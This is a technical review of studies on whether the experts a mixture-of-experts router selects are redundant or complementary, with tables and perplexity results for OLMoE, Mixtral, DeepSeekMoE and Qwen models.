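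Rarely used experts are also missing, because Tian and colleagues included only experts that had received at least 2,048 tokens. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 127 to 131 of the 256 experts in a layer met this condition. The excluded experts probably include narrow specialists.

### How well the selected experts fit the token

Experts that share many directions could still suit different tokens. To test this, Tian and colleagues combined the subspaces of all the experts selected for a token and measured how much of the token's hidden state lay outside them. They repeated this with the same number of other experts with similar loads. In layer 7 of DeepSeekMoE, 10.2% of the hidden state lay outside the selected experts' subspaces and 19.3% lay outside those of the other experts, a ratio of 1.90. The ratio was above 1 in all 18 layers, ranging from 1.012 to 1.901 with a median of 1.283.

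The experts are thus not interchangeable, even by this geometric measure. The size of the ratio matters more than whether it exceeds 1, because even an untrained linear router tends to send similar hidden states to the same expert, and Tian and colleagues fitted each subspace to the hidden states its expert received. Repeating the test with a random router would show how much of the fit comes from training.

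A good fit does not show that the selected experts complement one another either, because each might be a strong choice by itself. Judging a single expert is harder, since what it can add depends on what the others have already covered. Tian and colleagues ranked the selected experts by router score, although they all run in parallel in the model, and compared each one with experts from entirely different sets. The top expert covered more of the hidden state than its counterparts, but every lower-ranked expert covered less. When they instead kept the higher-ranked experts fixed and replaced only the next one, the selected expert covered more than its replacements in all 39 comparisons, which included every rank after the first in three layers each of OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE.

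### The two-by-two design

To separate the quality of an expert from the effect of the experts it is combined with, Tian and colleagues compared the selected expert with the highest-scoring expert that the router did not select. They added each candidate to the actual higher-ranked experts and, separately, to an alternative group of the same size. They then measured what share of the remaining unexplained part of the hidden state each candidate explains. For this test, the subspaces include the average position.

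Here is an invented example. The actual company leaves 40% of a hidden state unexplained, and the alternative company leaves 55%.

| Candidate | In the actual company | In the alternative company |
|---|---|---|
| Selected expert | 40% falls to 34%, so it explains 15% of the rest | 55% falls to 38.5%, so it explains 30% of the rest |
| Strongest rival | 40% falls to 35.2%, so it explains 12% of the rest | 55% falls to 42.9%, so it explains 22% of the rest |
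| Advantage of the selected expert | 3 points | 8 points |

The selected expert is better in both settings, but its advantage is 3 points with the other experts the router chose and 8 points in the other setting. The interaction is the difference, $3-8=-5$. It would be positive if the router combined experts that complement one another, because the selected expert would then have a larger advantage with the others the router chose.

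In the real models, the selected expert outperformed its rival in all 39 cases when combined with the experts that actually accompanied it. The interaction was negative in all 39, ranging from −1.0 to −10.2 points, with every 95% confidence interval below zero. The selected expert's advantage was often small. In layer 8 of OLMoE, it fell from 4.0 points for the second expert to 0.03 for the eighth, which is indistinguishable from zero.

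The negative interactions are unsurprising. The router scores each expert separately, so selection does not favour an expert that adds what the others lack, and experts that suit the same hidden state will tend to share directions.

Much of the narrowing also seems to come from how much the actual company covers, rather than from which experts are in it. When Tian and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the two companies left nearly the same amount unexplained, the average interaction in DeepSeekMoE shrank from −5.8 to −1.8 points but remained negative. Only about 6% of the cases met this condition, so they may not be typical.

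### What later experts do for the prediction

An expert can help without covering any new directions, because the model depends on the expert's output, not on the subspace of its inputs. So Tian and colleagues also measured next-token error. They kept the router's selection fixed, ran only the top expert in one layer, and then added the other selected experts one at a time. The last column is the sum of the published improvements for each layer.

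| Model and layer | Additions that clearly helped | Increase in perplexity with only the top expert |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 4 | 4 of 7 | 2.2% |
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 6 of 7 | 2.5% |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 7 of 7 | 26% |
| Mixtral, layer 8 | 1 of 1 | 0.3% |
| Mixtral, layer 16 | 1 of 1 | 0.2% |
| Mixtral, layer 32 | 1 of 1 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeekMoE, layer 7 | 0 of 5 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeekMoE, layer 14 | 2 of 5 | 0.8% |
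| DeepSeekMoE, layer 28 | 2 of 5 | 2.5% |

Later experts improved the prediction in 24 of the 39 comparisons. The other 15 were inconclusive, and 11 of these were in DeepSeekMoE. An inconclusive result doesn't prove that an expert is useless, but the confidence intervals rule out an improvement of more than about 0.7% in any of the 15.

The benefit of each additional expert falls quickly with rank. In OLMoE's last layer, the second expert lowered the error by 0.091 nats and the eighth by 0.003. Yet replacing all seven lower-ranked experts did more harm than replacing the top expert in that layer and in layer 8, though it did less harm in the other seven layers.

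Tian and colleagues also trained two versions of a small model from scratch. One ran 1 of 4 experts on each token, and the other ran 2 of 8 experts that were half as wide. The two versions had almost the same number of parameters and needed almost the same computation. Averaged over three random seeds each, validation loss was 5.124 with two active experts and 5.225 with one, which corresponds to about 10% lower perplexity with two. The gain was consistent, but it may not come from combining two experts' outputs, because choosing 2 of 8 also gives the router 28 possible combinations instead of 4. The models had only 27 million parameters and trained on 20 million tokens, so larger models might behave differently.

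### The case for a single expert

In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeekMoE, which runs 6 of 64 routed experts and 2 shared experts on each token. They concluded that the top routed expert closely approximates all six.

Their first evidence comes from comparing hidden states. They added either the top expert's weighted output or the outputs of all six experts to the hidden state that enters the expert layer. The two results had a cosine similarity of up to 0.95, and also gave nearly the same next-token predictions when converted directly.

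That similarity is a poor measure of how alike the experts are, because both vectors contain the same incoming hidden state, which can be much larger than anything the experts add. Suppose the incoming state has length 10, and two experts each add a vector of length 2, at right angles to it and to each other. The results are $(10,2,0)$ and $(10,0,2)$. Their cosine similarity is $100/104$, or 0.96, although the experts' contributions have nothing in common. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) found similarities above 0.95 between the hidden states of successive layers in parts of the models it studied, so even an entire layer can look almost redundant by this measure. Comparing only what the experts add would be more informative.

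The second piece of evidence is stronger because it measures the effect on prediction. With one routed expert instead of six, perplexity rose by only 5%. However, Chaudhari and colleagues plot the logarithm of perplexity, and if the 5% refers to that scale, perplexity itself rose by more. For a model with a log perplexity of 2.5 nats, a 5% increase would add 0.125 nats, which would raise perplexity by 13%.

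The two studies largely agree on DeepSeekMoE. Tian and colleagues also found that its later experts add little. Running only the top expert in one layer gave increases of 0.2% to 2.5%. If the layers they did not test resemble layers 7 and 14, the increases for all 27 expert layers would add up to about 17%. This rough estimate is of the same order as the figure in *MoE Lens*. The apparent conflict comes from generalising to all MoE models, since OLMoE behaves very differently.

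### Fewer experts in every layer

Tests that reduce the number of active experts throughout a model suggest that DeepSeekMoE is unusual. In *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction-tuned version of OLMoE had a perplexity of 10.89 with the usual eight active experts, 15.28 with four and 55.66 with two.

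The harm with two experts is far greater than the single-layer tests suggest. If OLMoE's other layers resembled layers 4 and 8, the separate increases in loss would add up to about 0.35 nats, but the actual increase was 1.63 nats. The studies used different texts and versions of the model, but the gap is large enough to suggest that errors build up as each layer passes an altered hidden state to the next. An expert that seems dispensable in one layer may be needed when other layers have also lost experts.

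Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, tested nine models on up to eleven benchmarks. Running about two thirds of the usual experts preserved 98.8% of performance on average. Running only one expert seriously damaged all nine models. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a later model with the same numbers of routed, active and shared experts as DeepSeekMoE, kept 61% of its average score, which fell from 43.6 to 26.7, while the other eight kept 17–27%. Its score on school mathematics problems fell further, from 63.1% to 14.9%. A single expert may be nearly enough to predict most tokens and still fail at tasks that need many correct steps in a row.

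The two shared experts may help explain this resilience, since they keep running whatever happens to the others, but they can't fully explain it. Ling-lite-1.5 also has 64 routed experts, 6 of them active, and 2 shared experts, yet its average fell from 59.5 to 13.8.

Part of the damage in such tests can come from changes in the weights rather than from the missing experts. Many models rescale the selected experts' weights to add up to 1, so when fewer experts run, each gets more weight than it had in training. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, measured this effect in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Running four experts instead of eight lowered MMLU accuracy from 81.65% to 77.00% with the usual rescaling, but only to 81.30% with corrected weights. The last four experts therefore added almost nothing to MMLU accuracy.

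OLMoE is trained without rescaling its weights, and the perplexities above were also computed without rescaling, so this problem does not affect them. When Cheng and colleagues rescaled the weights of four experts, perplexity rose from 15.28 to 27,852.

### Similar inputs and different functions

The experts selected for one token always receive the same hidden state, so redundancy depends on whether they compute the same thing from it, not on whether their inputs are similar. Suppose all hidden states lie along one line, at position $x$, and one expert outputs $x$ while another outputs $x^2$ along that line. Their subspaces are identical, so the second expert adds no new direction. But if the layer has to produce $x+x^2$, removing the second expert leaves an error of $x^2$. The second expert would therefore count as redundant under the geometric test, even though the prediction test would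 show that it is needed. This may be what happens in OLMoE, where later experts add little to the directions already covered but still improve the prediction.

The experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are far from interchangeable. When Chen and Yao ran eight random experts on each token instead of the eight the router chose, perplexity rose from 6.6 to 117. When they kept the router's choice but gave all eight experts equal weight, it rose only to 10.0. Yet this is one of the models in which Tian and colleagues found a separation index close to 1.

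The experts' outputs also don't need to interact within the layer. In the translation model described earlier, letting the selected experts exchange information brought no improvement, but running the same expert again on its own output did. *Same-Expert Iteration Improves a Translation MoE Where Expert Communication Does Not* suggests that the exchange didn't help because the experts' messages all derive from one shared input and the weighted sum already combines them, whereas the second run gives the expert a new input.

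Experts that receive different inputs may still compute the same function, so the converse inference fails too. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) constructs a layer in which several identical experts each receive a different input. In the smallest version, experts 1 and 2 both output 1 for inputs $a_1$ and $a_2$ and 0 for $b$, but the router sends $a_1$ to expert 1 and $a_2$ to expert 2. Their token distributions do not overlap, yet either expert could replace the other without changing any output.
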